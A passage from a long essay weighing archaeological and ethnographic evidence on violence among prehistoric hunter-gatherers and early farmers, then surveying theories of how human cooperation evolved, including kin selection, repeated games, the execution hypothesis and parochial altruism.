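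Glowacki checked the ethnographies and found that several describe wars missing from Fry and Söderberg's count. Fry and Söderberg counted only specific killings, so general descriptions of warfare did not add to a society's total. For the Yukaghir of Siberia, they list one event, a case of cannibalism during starvation. But the same ethnography reports that the Yukaghir watched for neighbouring peoples in order to kill them, and that in one attack raiders killed a watchman and sleeping warriors and seized the camp. The ethnography of the Andaman Islanders describes dawn raids and counterattacks that could continue for years. Glowacki found similar passages about the Kaska, the Micmac and the Paiute.

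He is right that a zero in this study doesn't mean peace. The missing wars probably also bias the percentages, since ethnographers can collect the details of a recent murder more easily than a list of those killed in an old war. However, many of the descriptions date from decades after the fighting stopped, and nobody can work out a death rate from them.

The disagreement is also partly about definitions. In a 2012 study, the primatologist Richard Wrangham and Glowacki defined war as an attack by a coalition from one group on one or more members of another. If three brothers ambushed a man from the next band because he killed their father, Wrangham and Glowacki would call it war, while Fry and Söderberg would probably call it personal revenge. Glowacki calculates that 13 more of the 148 events could count as violence between groups, which would raise the share from 34 to 43 percent. He also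 reports that the anthropologist Raymond Hames, in *Pacifying Hunter-Gatherers* (2019), got 50.8 percent after removing the unclear cases.

Definitions affect surveys of whole societies in the same way. Fry had earlier found no warfare in 20 of 28 nomadic foraging societies. Boehm found conflict between bands in 59 percent of the 49 societies he surveyed, but many of these conflicts were single acts of revenge. Rutar (2023), in *The prehistory of violence and war*, attributes the dispute partly to definitions, but more to how researchers choose their societies and sources. He concludes that probably only a minority of nomadic forager societies had war.

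Fry and Söderberg had also criticised Bowles for claiming that war was common among mobile foragers. In *Comment on Fry and Soderberg*, Bowles (2013) replied that he had made no such claim. He had asked whether war affected the evolution of human social behaviour. Even rare wars could have done so if winning or losing made a large difference to how many children people left.

### Foragers among other foragers

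The best evidence for forager warfare comes from places where foragers lived next to other foragers. The Mbuti of the Congo rainforest had no wars in the twentieth century, but some of them got 60 percent of their calories by trading with farmers, so we can't learn much from them about how foragers treated neighbours of equal strength. Wrangham and Glowacki therefore looked only at regions where nomadic foragers lived next to other nomadic foragers. According to Glowacki, they found evidence of war in all six regions, including raids, ambushes and border zones that people avoided. They didn't report how often wars happened or how many people died.

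Australia is by far the largest such region, since foragers occupied almost the entire continent until Europeans began to settle there in 1788. The political scientist Azar Gat, in *Proving communal warfare among hunter-gatherers* (2015), argues that this makes it the closest we can get to observing human life before farming. He thinks the violence among its peoples is enough to refute the idea of a peaceful past.

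Christophe Darmangeat's *Vanished Wars of Australia* (2019) collects accounts of 165 collective fights between Aboriginal groups. At least ten people died in each of 32 of these fights. Darmangeat argues that archaeologists would have trouble finding any trace of such fights, which is another reason not to take the lack of early massacre sites as proof of peace.

Along the Murray River in south-eastern Australia, early observers described open battles that caused many injuries but few deaths. Groups often fought them to settle grievances before a ceremony or trade. Secret revenge attacks and night raids killed far more people. The Murray region is unusually fertile, so this evidence is less open to the objection that most recent foragers lived on poor land.

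These accounts also have weaknesses. Thomson and Halstead note that the earliest observers knew little about Aboriginal societies, while later ones arrived after decades of contact, during which settlers had sometimes hunted Aboriginal people. Observers were also more likely to record a fight that killed ten people than a year without fighting. And in the Western Desert, where groups often let each other cross their land, war seems to have been much less common. The Australian evidence makes it very hard to argue that war requires farming, but we can't use it to work out what percentage of people died in war.

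### How much societies differ

The records do show that some foragers were far more violent than others. Gurven and Kaplan give these violent death shares:

| People | Deaths in the sample | Violent death share |
|---|---|---|
| Hadza, Tanzania | 125 | 3.2% |
| Ache after settling, Paraguay | 104 | 4.2% |
| !Kung, southern Africa | 343 | at most 11.7% (includes accidents) |
| Hiwi, Venezuela | 139 | 30.2% |
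| Ache in the forest, Paraguay | 382 | 55.5% |

As with the Ache, outsiders caused most of the Hiwi war deaths.

A widely read figure for violence among the Hadza, a popular example of peaceful foragers, is misleading. Works in Progress puts their violent death rate at 6.6 per 100,000 people per year, slightly below that of the United States. According to a footnote, this figure comes from Gurven and Kaplan's finding that 3.2 percent of Hadza deaths were violent, converted using forager death rates from the same study. But Thomson and Halstead use a typical death rate of about 3,000 per 100,000 people per year, which would make the violent death rate about 96 per 100,000.

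A more direct calculation uses Gurven and Kaplan's own data on the Hadza, which include four violent deaths in 6,893 person-years (a person-year is one person living for one year), or 58 per 100,000. Thomson and Halstead's full report attributes the 6.6 to a different source, a count by the anthropologist Frank Marlowe that includes only Hadza killed by other Hadza. The footnote therefore seems to cite the wrong study.

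Four deaths are too few to give a precise rate, since a true rate anywhere from about 16 to 150 could have produced that number by chance. The Hadza were probably less violent than most of the foragers on Thomson and Halstead's list, but there's little reason to think they were as safe as modern Americans. Using 58 instead of 6.6 wouldn't change the list's median of 124, because both are below it.

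The figures for more violent societies are uncertain too. The Murngin of northern Australia have the highest rate on Thomson and Halstead's list, 330 per 100,000 per year. The anthropologist Lloyd Warner counted 100 war deaths over 20 years, then doubled the number because he felt sure he had missed some. Without the doubling, the rate would be about 165.

The anthropologist Richard Lee recorded 22 killings among the !Kung, about half of them connected with two men. Works in Progress places these killings within 35 years and a population of about 400, which would give a rate of roughly 160 per 100,000 people per year. If the killings people remembered came from a wider area with 1,500 inhabitants, the rate would be about 42.

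Even counting errors this large can't fully explain the differences, which also appear within a single people. Gurven and Kaplan's data imply that the violent death rate of the Ache fell from roughly 1,200 per 100,000 per year in the forest to roughly 40 after they settled on reservations in the 1970s. Gurven and Kaplan attribute the fall in homicide to missionaries and the state, and attacks by outsiders had also ended. The Ache can't have evolved new instincts or greater intelligence in that time. The change shows how much violence depends on circumstances, so a high rate of killing is no better evidence of inborn temperament than a low one.

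### Peace between neighbours

The same records describe a lot of cooperation between groups. For example, the Walbiri and the Yanmadjari traded and intermarried. The Walbiri had two traditional enemies, the Warramunga and the Waringari, but were generally at peace with at least 11 other neighbouring groups, according to Works in Progress's summary of Meggitt's ethnography. Glowacki adds that the Walbiri sometimes met even hostile neighbours between raids for trade and rituals.

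Some foragers had formal ways to end a war. In the Andaman Islands, the group that had attacked last invited its enemies to a ceremony. The visitors acted out their anger, and then both sides wept together, exchanged weapons and gifts, and shared a camp for a few days. Among the Ona of Tierra del Fuego, each side shot blunted arrows at the other before they renewed friendly relations. These customs are evidence of war, but they also show that foragers could make peace without a ruler to impose it.

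Some neighbouring groups avoided war without being friendly. One researcher found two neighbouring San bands in southern Africa that hadn't intermarried for about 15 years, although both had young people old enough to marry. Still, the records probably make relations between foragers look worse than they were because, as Glowacki notes, ethnographers are more likely to write about a war than about the absence of one.

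## How violent prehistory was overall, and when war began

Archaeologists usually report violence as a share of deaths, while anthropologists often report the number of killings per year. Using both kinds of evidence together requires converting one measure into the other.

Researchers convert the share of deaths caused by violence into a violent death rate by multiplying it by the death rate from all causes. Thomson and Halstead use 3,001 deaths per 100,000 people per year, the median of five hunter-gatherer societies in Gurven and Kaplan's study. A share of 1 percent then becomes 30 violent deaths per 100,000 people per year, and 14 percent becomes 420. In a population of 500, the lower rate would mean one killing about every seven years, and the higher rate about two a year.

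The rate of violent death per 100,000 people per year is a better guide to how dangerous a society is than the share of deaths caused by violence, because the share also depends on how many people die of other causes. In a modern country with 1,000 deaths per 100,000 people per year, a 3 percent share would mean 30 violent deaths. Among foragers, whose overall death rate is about three times as high, it would mean about 90. But nobody knows the overall death rate of prehistoric people, so their rate of violent death is uncertain. A 14 percent share would mean a rate of 280 if the overall death rate was 2,000 per 100,000, and 560 if it was 4,000.

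### Pinker's figure and a lower one

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, the recent hunter-gatherers on Pinker's list average 14 percent and the prehistoric sites 15 percent. Halstead and Thomson's article in Works in Progress treats the 14 percent as his figure for prehistoric hunter-gatherers, which gives the rate of 420. Pinker mainly wanted to compare societies with and without states. He wasn't trying to estimate violence before farming, but many readers have used his figures that way.

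Thomson and Halstead's own estimate for prehistoric hunter-gatherers, from their 2022 report, is about 100.

| Population | Violent deaths per 100,000 people per year |
|---|---|
| Recent foragers, Pinker's average (war only) | 420 |
| Early farmers, Thomson and Halstead's estimate from bones | about 275 |
| Recent foragers, Thomson and Halstead's median | 124 |
| Prehistoric hunter-gatherers, Thomson and Halstead's estimate from bones | about 100 |
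| The world in the twentieth century | about 73 |
| Jamaica, the country with the highest homicide rate | 52 |
| The world, 2004–2021 | about 8 |

The twentieth-century figure follows from Thomson and Halstead's statement that their median for recent foragers is about 1.7 times as high. If they are right, prehistoric life was much more dangerous than life today, but only somewhat more dangerous than life in the twentieth century. They add that modern medicine saved many wounded people then, so foragers may not have been more violent, only more likely to die of their wounds. Pinker considers this speculative.

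### What the lower figure depends on

Thomson and Halstead used a dataset that Gómez and colleagues published in 2016, and tried to keep only people who lived by hunting and gathering. Their final sample has 13,732 skeletons from around 150 sites, compared with Pinker's 21 sites. Every site on Pinker's list has multiple burials, which makes massacres more likely to appear, while Thomson and Halstead's sample also includes many burials of one or a few people.

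Thomson and Halstead also reclassified some skeletons as hunter-gatherers. Gómez and colleagues had counted most of the Jomon people of Japan as farmers, but Thomson and Halstead moved 1,559 of them after consulting Hisashi Nakao, who led the Japanese study. On the advice of the archaeologist Robert Kelly, they did the same with 7,342 people from California and the Arctic. These decisions seem right, since the people involved lived mainly by hunting and gathering. But the reclassified skeletons make up about 65 percent of the final sample, and including them lowers the share of skeletons with lethal marks from about 3 percent to 1.9 percent.

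Thomson and Halstead then corrected for killings that archaeologists can't see. They guessed that 20 percent of killings left no mark an archaeologist could find, and that in most of the sample, later damage to the bones hid 30 percent of the rest. That leaves 56 percent of killings visible (0.8 × 0.7), and dividing 1.9 percent by 0.56 gives about 3.4 percent. Multiplying that by the death rate gives a little over 100 per 100,000. For skeletons more than 14,000 years old, they assumed that damage had hidden half the cases.

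The 20 percent may be too low. Thomson and Halstead chose it partly because blunt weapons caused most of the injuries that the anthropologist Virginia Estabrook found on prehistoric European bones. But blunt weapons break bones more reliably than arrows do, so they would account for most of the damaged bones even if people had often killed each other in other ways. If two killings in three left no mark, as Milner's study of single arrow wounds might suggest, the corrected share would be about 8 percent and the rate about 240.

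Even that is well below 420. The gap between the two archaeological estimates is larger than it looks, because Pinker's 15 percent includes no correction for missing marks. His figure is about eight times Thomson and Halstead's uncorrected figure, and they calculate that their method would raise his to about 25 percent.

They write that "a lot of it is guesswork" when describing their method of correction, and they advise against confident estimates of average violence before farming. Neither is an archaeologist. Pinker reviewed the report and predicted that it would be the standard reference for years, but said he didn't agree with all of its conclusions. The Works in Progress article quotes his praise but leaves out his disagreement. Roscoe, another reviewer, called the data on deaths in war exceptionally fragile, but thought the estimates were probably about as good as anyone could produce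 for now.

The bones and the ethnographies give similar results, 3.4 and 3.7 percent, which appears to support the report, but the agreement may be partly luck. The ethnographic figure is a median of only eight societies, and slightly different guesses about missing marks would have changed the figure from the bones a good deal.

The share of remains with signs of lethal violence also varies widely between sites, which a single average doesn't show. At Muge in Portugal, none of 308 skeletons has such signs. At Indian Knoll in Kentucky, 48 of 880 do, and at Ofnet in Germany, 16 of the 34 skulls arranged in a cave do. Four sites (Indian Knoll, Ofnet, Jebel Sahaba and Nataruk) account for 37 percent of all the victims in the sample.

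### Deep roots or shallow roots

None of these figures shows when war began, because a high rate of killing could come entirely from homicide. Researchers who hold the deep-roots view think war is part of our evolutionary past. Some trace it to the ancestor we share with chimpanzees and bonobos, while others think it evolved later. Those who hold the shallow-roots view think war arose mainly in the last 10,000 to 15,000 years, as people settled in one place, lived closer together and developed social hierarchies.

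The case for shallow roots depends heavily on what archaeologists have not found. They know of no clear sign of war before Jebel Sahaba, and no fortifications or specialised weapons from most of the time before farming. The Ice Age cave paintings of Europe include no undisputed picture of people killing each other. Ferguson concludes in *War Before History* (2008) that war emerged out of "a warless background". He says most archaeologists take a middle position, agreeing that there is no evidence of war among many early peoples but not going so far as to say that there was a time before war.

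A lack of specialised weapons is weak evidence of peace, because hunting spears can also kill people. Thomson and Halstead report that such weapons are largely absent from the early farming period, when massacres certainly happened. A lack of fortifications is also weak evidence, because nomads have little reason to build walls around a camp they will soon leave, and recent foragers have fought wars without fortifications.

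Rock art is hard to use as evidence for either side. Ferguson notes that researchers can often date images of fighting only to within a few thousand years, so either foragers or farmers may have made a given picture. People also disagree about what some images show, such as a scene from eastern Spain that some see as a flanking manoeuvre and others as a ritual.

The lack of early evidence for war would be more informative if more early skeletons had been found. Thomson and Halstead's sample contains only 154 that are definitely more than 14,000 years old, and two of them show signs of lethal violence. The sample includes only two sites from sub-Saharan Africa, where our species has spent most of its history, one from before the Holocene and one from after it began.

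Estabrook compared periods by the severity of injuries rather than the percentage of damaged skeletons, which is lower when bones are badly preserved. In Europe, 9 percent of injuries from the Middle Palaeolithic, the age of the Neanderthals, had contributed to death. This rose to 19 percent in the Upper Palaeolithic, which began about 45,000 years ago, and to 48 percent among the last hunter-gatherers before farming. The rise fits the view that conflict became deadlier before farming arrived. But better weapons could have the same effect, since the bow would make quarrels more lethal even if they were no more frequent.

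Exchange is good evidence that groups sometimes got along, but it can't show that they never fought. When archaeologists find stone or shell far from its source, people may have passed it from group to group. Works in Progress lists trading networks, wide family ties and loose group membership among the things that helped foragers keep the peace. But raiders can carry objects too, and people may trade with one neighbour and fight another, as the Walbiri did.

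### What two recent reviews conclude

*The Origins of War* (2024), by Hugo Meijer, a researcher at Sciences Po, surveys the archaeological evidence for violence, following humans as they spread from Africa through the Near East, Europe, Australia, north-east Asia and the Americas. Meijer concludes that both views are only partly right. Killing is very old in the human lineage, but relations between groups ranged from peaceful cooperation to conflict, depending on the time and place.

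Glowacki reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. Drawing on studies of foragers and apes in a 2024 review, he argues that small-scale war and cooperation between groups are both older than farming and probably at least as old as *Homo sapiens*. The earliest clear archaeological evidence of war is much later, so the case for such early war is indirect and depends on how well recent foragers represent earlier ones.

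The two reviewers disagree about what came before our species. In a companion paper, *Janus faced* (2024), Meijer argues that humans inherited a tendency toward group killing from a chimpanzee-like ancestor. On this account, early humans adapted the skills of cooperative hunting to killing each other, and later became more peaceful as culture accumulated and natural selection favoured tamer temperaments. Glowacki thinks there is only weak evidence that humans inherited either war or peace from that ancestor, because six to nine million years is long enough for behaviour to change completely. His caution seems justified, because Meijer's archaeological survey can't support a claim about behaviour that old, so the claim has to depend on comparisons with living apes.

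Glowacki also points out that if war requires commanders, fortifications and many deaths, then it is recent almost by definition, because early foragers had neither commanders nor forts. Wolves and some ants also have war under the broader definition that he and Wrangham use. Forts and mass graves are good evidence only of war in the narrower sense, so some people who think war is recent and some who think it is ancient may both be right about what they call war.

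### How the choice of sample affects the answer

The choice of cases matters as well as the definition. Rutar notes that some researchers group nomadic foragers with settled foragers who have social ranks. This makes foragers in general look warlike, even if war was uncommon among the nomads, who were probably the majority for most of prehistory.

The same problem affects the skeletons. Thomson and Halstead's sample includes 857 from the Palaeolithic, which ended 11,700 years ago, and 34 of them (4 percent) have lethal marks. Without the burials at Jebel Sahaba, the figure is 9 in 759, or 1.2 percent. Supporters of deep roots can argue that similar sites have yet to be found. But the people buried at Jebel Sahaba were partly settled and lived in the last 1 percent of the period, so supporters of shallow roots can answer that these burials are weak evidence about the rest of it. Another thousand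 skeletons from before 14,000 years ago would help settle this more than any new analysis of the existing ones.

The problem is less severe in the Holocene, but it remains. Just over half of Thomson and Halstead's whole sample comes from central California. Even when there are enough sites to make an average look precise, it can reflect where archaeologists have dug more than how most people lived.

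### Farming and massacres

The evidence that killing increased with farming is stronger, because many skeletons are available from both hunter-gatherers and early farmers. In Thomson and Halstead's data, 5.2 percent of 12,477 early farmers have marks of lethal violence, compared with 1.9 percent of the hunter-gatherers. The corrected figures are 9.2 and 3.4 percent.

Farming gave people more to fight over, including stored food, and made it harder to leave. A forager who fears an attack can walk away and find food elsewhere, but a farmer who flees loses the fields, the house and the stored grain. As settlements grew and some people gained rank over others, leaders could organise larger attacks and perhaps keep more of the gains.

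About 7,000 years ago, attackers at Talheim in southern Germany killed at least 34 people, 16 of them children, and threw the bodies into a pit. Most of the victims had head wounds from adzes, stone tools that local farmers used to work wood, so the killers probably came from another farming community with the same culture. The skeletons have no defensive wounds, which suggests that the victims were running away. One group of the dead, apparently local people, included men and young children but no women. Some researchers infer that the attackers took the women captive, though the women may have escaped.

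Other farming sites have similar remains. At Schletz in Austria, a settlement surrounded by ditches, 66 of the dead were victims of violence. Thomson and Halstead list eight possible massacre sites, some of them disputed, with 268 victims in total. These make up 41 percent of the violent deaths among the early farmers they studied. Among the hunter-gatherers, they consider Nataruk the only clear case of a massacre.

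These sites may exaggerate the difference because massacres attract archaeologists. But if we leave out all 268 victims, about 3.1 percent of the remaining farmers still have marks of lethal injuries. *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe* gives a similar average for skull injuries alone, though lethal skull injuries range from 0.5 percent of individuals in northern Spain to 5 percent in Britain.

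The gap between farmers and hunter-gatherers also depends on how we classify three Basketmaker sites in the American Southwest, where 123 of 199 skeletons have marks of lethal violence. The Basketmakers were turning from foraging to farming, and Thomson and Halstead count these three communities as farmers because they depended heavily on maize. That is reasonable, but if we counted them as hunter-gatherers, the rate for farmers would fall from 5.2 to about 4.3 percent, and the rate for hunter-gatherers would rise from 1.9 to about 2.8 percent.

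*A massacre of early Neolithic farmers in the high Pyrenees*, a study of killings at Els Trocs in Spain, suggests that people have a deep-rooted tendency to favour their own kin and fear strangers. This may help explain why massacres are possible at all, but it can't explain why they became more common with farming, since foragers presumably had the tendency too.

There is also no good reason to think that farmers were simply crueller in war. According to *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, foragers and other people without states commonly attacked the places where their enemies lived, with little separation between fighters and everyone else. Massacres by small groups may therefore be older than Talheim. Larger villages put more potential victims in one place, and a mass grave is much easier to find than the remains of a few people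 who died around a campfire.

Rank may be partly a result of war as well as a cause. *War both reduced and increased inequality over the past ten thousand years* compares fortified settlements and finds that conflict often coincided with increasingly unequal house sizes, but sometimes, especially in earlier periods, with falling inequality. This makes it hard to treat rank as an independent condition that farmers acquired first and fought over later.

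### Skulls from the ancient Middle East

If farming by itself caused more violence, the effect should appear soon after people adopted it. The Middle East is a good place to check because people there began farming very early. In *Violence Trends in the Ancient Middle East between 12,000 and 400 BCE*, Baten, Benati and Sołtysiak (2023) collected data on 3,539 people aged 15 or over from Turkey, Iran, Iraq, Syria, Lebanon, Israel and Jordan. They counted weapon wounds and skull injuries above the line where a hat brim would sit, and found that 323 people (9.1 percent) had at least one. This figure includes healed wounds, so it measures violence in general, not the share of people who died violently.

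Injuries were relatively rare in the earliest period, which lasted until about 4500 BC and included thousands of years of farming. They peaked in the Chalcolithic, or Copper Age, from about 4500 to 3300 BC, then became less common in the Early and Middle Bronze Age and had increased again by the Iron Age. Injury rates didn't differ significantly between large and small settlements, so the rise wasn't confined to the first towns.

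The delay is evidence against a simple link between farming and violence. Baten and colleagues suggest that farmers could avoid each other while the population was still small. In the Copper Age, more people crowded together, new elites competed for resources, and the first states were too weak to settle disputes. Later, stronger states had courts and written laws and protected trade. The researchers think this reduced violence, but say they can't show that it was the cause. They add that Bronze Age armies became more professional, so fewer ordinary people may have fought.

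Scientific American's *Ancient Skulls Reveal Shifts in Human Violence across Millennia* also links the increases to a changing climate, and a 300-year drought did come near the start of the Iron Age. But Baten and colleagues found no significant effect of drought and cold across the whole series.

The series is less informative about the change from foraging to farming. Baten and colleagues combined the last hunter-gatherers with the first farmers because their injury rates were almost identical, and 1,078 of the 1,186 people in the combined group come from Turkey. Some other places and periods have very small samples, with only 12 skeletons from Copper Age Mesopotamia. Still, the early figures don't fit well with the idea that farming quickly made people violent everywhere. The Jomon also lived in villages for thousands of years with few signs of killing, so settling down doesn't seem to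 have been enough to make people violent either.

### What a careful reader can conclude

Most of the evidence suggests that violence caused between 2 and 8 percent of deaths among prehistoric hunter-gatherers as a whole, though the share was far higher in some communities and close to zero in others. An average of 14 or 15 percent looks too high. War in the form of small raids probably existed before farming, but nobody can say how common it was more than 14,000 years ago. Large massacres are much better documented among farmers than among hunter-gatherers.

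The argument about AI starts from the claim that prehistoric people were fairly peaceful, or at least fairly cooperative. They weren't peaceful by today's standards, since even if only 2 percent of deaths were violent, the rate would be about 60 per 100,000 people a year, several times the present world average. The claim that they were fairly cooperative is much better supported. Members of the same group had to cooperate to survive, and separate groups often kept on good terms with at least some of their neighbours without a ruler forcing them to.

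## How human cooperation evolved, and what it required

Foragers cooperated without rulers or police, which is hard to explain by natural selection. Selection favours traits that help their bearers leave descendants, and someone who takes risks for others should, other things being equal, leave fewer than a neighbour who accepts help and gives none. Biologists and anthropologists have proposed several explanations, each of which holds only under certain conditions.

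Under some conditions, people benefit from cooperating, as when a trader stays honest to keep a customer. If those conditions last for thousands of generations, people can also evolve social instincts, such as sympathy and shame, that lead them to cooperate even when they don't benefit. For example, someone might return a lost wallet in a foreign city, despite usually having nothing to gain by it.

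### Relatives and repeated dealings

The simplest explanation is kin selection. Relatives share genes, so a gene that inclines people to help their relatives can spread if enough of those relatives carry it too. According to Hamilton's rule, which the biologist William Hamilton worked out in the 1960s, this happens when

rb > c

Here c is the number of surviving offspring the helper loses by helping, and b is the number the relative gains. Relatedness, r, is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Helping at the loss of one child therefore spreads if it gives a sibling more than two extra children, or a cousin more than eight.

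Kin selection explains much of childcare, but it can't explain the scale of human cooperation. The New Atlantis' *On the Origin of Cooperation* points out that hunter-gatherers deal extensively with non-relatives, even in societies of a few hundred people.

People who aren't related can still cooperate if they expect to meet again. Game theorists study this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, so two self-interested players get 1 point each when they could have had 3.

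Now suppose that after every round there is a chance p of another, and that each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. A player who always cooperates can expect

3 + 3p + 3p² + … = 3/(1 − p)

A player who defects at once gets 5, and then 1 in every later round:

5 + p + p² + … = 5 + p/(1 − p)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3/(1 − p) ≥ 5 + p/(1 − p). Multiplying both sides by 1 − p gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4p, so p must be at least 1/2. At exactly 1/2, both choices are worth 6. If p is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting is worth 14.

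To cooperate, the players need to recognise each other, notice a defection and be likely enough to interact again, but they don't need to like each other. These conditions make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it, because if each player expects the other to defect every time, neither gains by being the only one to cooperate.

### When the defector can remove its partner

In that example the victim survives to retaliate. If the defector can instead eliminate its partner in the first round and then collect k in every later round, defecting is worth 5 + kp/(1 − p). Cooperation then holds only if p is at least 2/(5 − k), by the same steps as before.

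| What the survivor gets per round alone (k) | Chance of another round needed for cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 2.5 | 80% |
| 3 or more | no chance is high enough |

If k is 3, the attacker does as well alone as it would with a cooperative partner, and keeps the extra 2 from the first round. A longer future doesn't help sustain cooperation, because nobody is left to punish the attacker. If k is 0, the attacker needs its partner, and cooperation is easier to sustain than in the original game.

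The table assumes that the attack always succeeds. If the attacker has only an even chance of winning, and otherwise dies and gets nothing more, then even with k at 3 cooperation holds when the chance of another round is at least 57 percent. If the attacker wins nine times in ten, that chance must be at least 87 percent. Foragers usually faced something like the even odds, because a man who attacked a neighbour could easily die in the attempt or be killed later by the victim's brothers.

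### Reputation and dependence

People also help someone who has never helped them if they hear that the person is generous to others. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity. Suppose a helper gives up c, and a good reputation could later bring help worth b. Helping then benefits the helper on average only if the chance that the later helper has heard about it is greater than c/b. If a helper gives up 1 and could later receive 4, the news has to reach more than one potential helper in four. Gossip makes this much easier, but as The New Atlantis explains, it needs a language that can express who did what, and when. Reputation stops encouraging cooperation when people can hide what they do or no longer need anyone's good opinion.

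The anthropologist Robert Boyd (2014) notes that even dealings between two people often depend on norms that third parties enforce.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello puts more weight on dependence. In his account, early humans came to rely on foraging together, so each person benefited from keeping capable partners alive and from being someone others would choose as a partner. A hunter who can't catch food alone, for example, benefits from feeding a partner who is ill. The condition for helping resembles Hamilton's rule, but with the helper's stake in the partner's survival in place of relatedness.

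Childcare increased this dependence, because human children need food and protection for many years and mothers can rarely provide all of it. In *Zoon politikon*, Gintis, van Schaik and Boehm (2019) argue that shared child-rearing, meat from large animals, fire and lethal weapons together gave an advantage to people who could persuade others in moral terms. People have a strong reason to cooperate while they depend on each other. In the game above, losing an indispensable partner makes k small, but k rises as soon as the survivor finds a replacement.

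### Groups that killed their bullies

None of this deals well with a violent man who takes what he wants. Christopher Boehm argues that the rest of the band united against him. He describes the band as a coalition ready to use force to protect its members and to kill those who get seriously out of line. According to Works in Progress, he found that 42 percent of the hunter-gatherer societies in his sample were known to have executed people for bullying or intimidating the group. Ethnographers may well have missed executions in some of the others.

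Among the !Kung of southern Africa, for example, 13 of the 22 killings that Richard Lee recorded were related, directly or indirectly, to the actions of two men, Gau and Twi. One of the !Kung compared Gau to a lion, and Twi's family called him dangerous. Other members of the group eventually killed both men. A man named /Xashe shot Twi in the hip with a poisoned arrow. When people tried to help Twi suck out the poison, he stabbed a woman in the cheek and shot her husband in the back. Everyone then took cover and shot at him. When he was too weak to fight, he told them to finish him, and they did.

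Boehm thinks that killings like this changed human nature. In *The moral consequences of social selection*, he argues that bands acted against thieves and cheats as well as bullies, and that people could avoid punishment only by controlling themselves. He thinks the conscience is what lets people do this. Over many generations, people who couldn't restrain themselves would have left fewer children.

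Richard Wrangham developed this into what he calls the execution hypothesis. In *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, Wrangham (2021) compares human executions with 13 severe gang attacks on male chimpanzees by members of their own group. The chimpanzees showed little sign of planning. The dominant male joined the attackers in six cases and was the victim in only three, so the attacks tended to help bullies rather than remove them. Wrangham thinks humans were better able to remove bullies because language let them agree on a victim beforehand and kill him by surprise, at little risk to themselves.

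This kind of enforcement depends on people being roughly equal in their ability to kill each other. A poisoned arrow kills a strong man as well as a weak one, and even the best fighter can be killed in his sleep. Hobbes similarly wrote that the weakest can kill the strongest, by secret plotting or by joining with others. If arrows couldn't have hurt Twi, it wouldn't have mattered how many of his neighbours agreed that he should die.

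People who hate a bully may still be too afraid to stop him. Works in Progress describes Moawa, a headman among the Yanomami, a farming people in the Amazon. He personally murdered at least 22 people, and even people in his own village despised him, but they were also terrified of him.

The execution hypothesis has other weaknesses, several of which Wrangham acknowledges. Nobody has formally modeled when the weaker members of a group gain by killing a dominant one, who may also be useful to them, and nobody knows how often early humans executed each other. Records of recent foragers give some reason for doubt, since executions within the group were rare among the killings Fry and Söderberg collected. But revenge on a particular killer was more common and may also have removed violent men. Fear of execution could have restrained many people even if few were executed, but that restraint isn't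 the same as an inherited change in temperament.

A coalition that can kill a tyrant can also kill anyone else. Wrangham writes that people risked death for being rivals or troublemakers, or for seeming to bring bad luck. Such a system rewards conformity to the group's norms, whether those norms are good or bad.

Punishment can also do more harm than good. In *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, Han, Duong and Perc (2024) modelled players who could give up some of their own payoff to punish defectors or reward cooperators. Punishment usually produced more cooperation than reward did, but a lower total payoff once the losses from punishing were subtracted.

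### Tamer but still dangerous

Wrangham's account relies on a distinction between two kinds of aggression. Reactive aggression is an emotional response to a threat or insult, as in a bar fight. Planned aggression, which psychologists usually call proactive, is a deliberate attack for some purpose, as in an ambush. In an execution, people use planned aggression to kill someone who is too prone to reactive aggression.

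The self-domestication hypothesis is that humans became less prone to reactive aggression in much the same way as dogs and other domestic animals, but without another species breeding them. *Homo sapiens* differs from earlier humans in several ways that also distinguish domestic animals from their wild relatives. Our faces and molars became smaller, our bodies lighter and the differences between the sexes less marked, starting about 300,000 years ago, and our braincases have shrunk over the last 30,000 years. Some genetic evidence also supports the hypothesis. The activity of the gene BAZ1B seems to have changed in our species in a way that affects neural crest cells, which help to form the face in the embryo and may also influence temperament.

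Critics can explain many of these changes separately. Softer, cooked food could have led to smaller teeth, for example, and less strenuous lives to lighter bones. Wrangham himself says that the traits of domestication don't always appear together, and that the link between neural crest cells and tameness is plausible but unproven. The most direct test so far found injuries in about 5 percent of both Neanderthal and *Homo sapiens* skulls. This is weak evidence for either side, because hunting accidents also cause injuries and our thinner skulls may break more easily.

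Even if self-domestication happened, executions may not have caused it. *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* (Wrangham, 2019) reviews nine proposals, including competition between groups and women's choice of partners. Bonobos are much less aggressive than chimpanzees, yet they don't carry out planned executions. Female bonobos join forces to defeat aggressive males, which may have reduced those males' chances of fathering young.

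Less reactive aggression doesn't mean less violence of every kind. *Honor in the Wild*, following Wrangham, links better self-control to a greater capacity for planned attacks. The same self-control that makes people easier to live with also helps them wait quietly outside an enemy camp to attack at dawn.

### How war could favour generosity

Darwin suggested that tribes with many brave and loyal members would defeat other tribes, and these qualities would spread. But within each tribe, the brave die more often than the cowards. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) built a computer model to see whether success in war could outweigh this disadvantage.

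Each simulated person is either altruistic or not toward their own group, and either tolerant or parochial toward outsiders. Altruists sacrifice a benefit of 0.01 to produce one of 0.02 that their whole group shares. Tolerant people gain from peaceful dealings with other groups, while parochial people are hostile to outsiders and give up those gains. Only parochial altruists fight, because the others are either friendly to outsiders or unwilling to risk their lives.

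The model has 20 groups, each with 26 members of a single generation, which corresponds to about 78 people of all ages. A quarter of each new generation moves to another group at random. When groups meet, they are more likely to be hostile if more of their members are parochial. A hostile meeting is more likely to become a war if one side has a much larger share of fighters. War kills 14 percent of the fighters on both sides, and if the stronger side wins, it also kills some of the remaining losers. Children from the winning group then take the places of the dead.

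Within any one group, tolerant people who aren't altruists leave the most offspring. But groups with many parochial altruists tend to win wars and take over the land of groups with few. Over thousands of generations, the population spent most of its time in one of two states:

| | Peaceful state | Warlike state |
|---|---|---|
| Parochial altruists in the population | 4% | about 67% |
| Meetings between groups that are hostile | 24% | about 75% |

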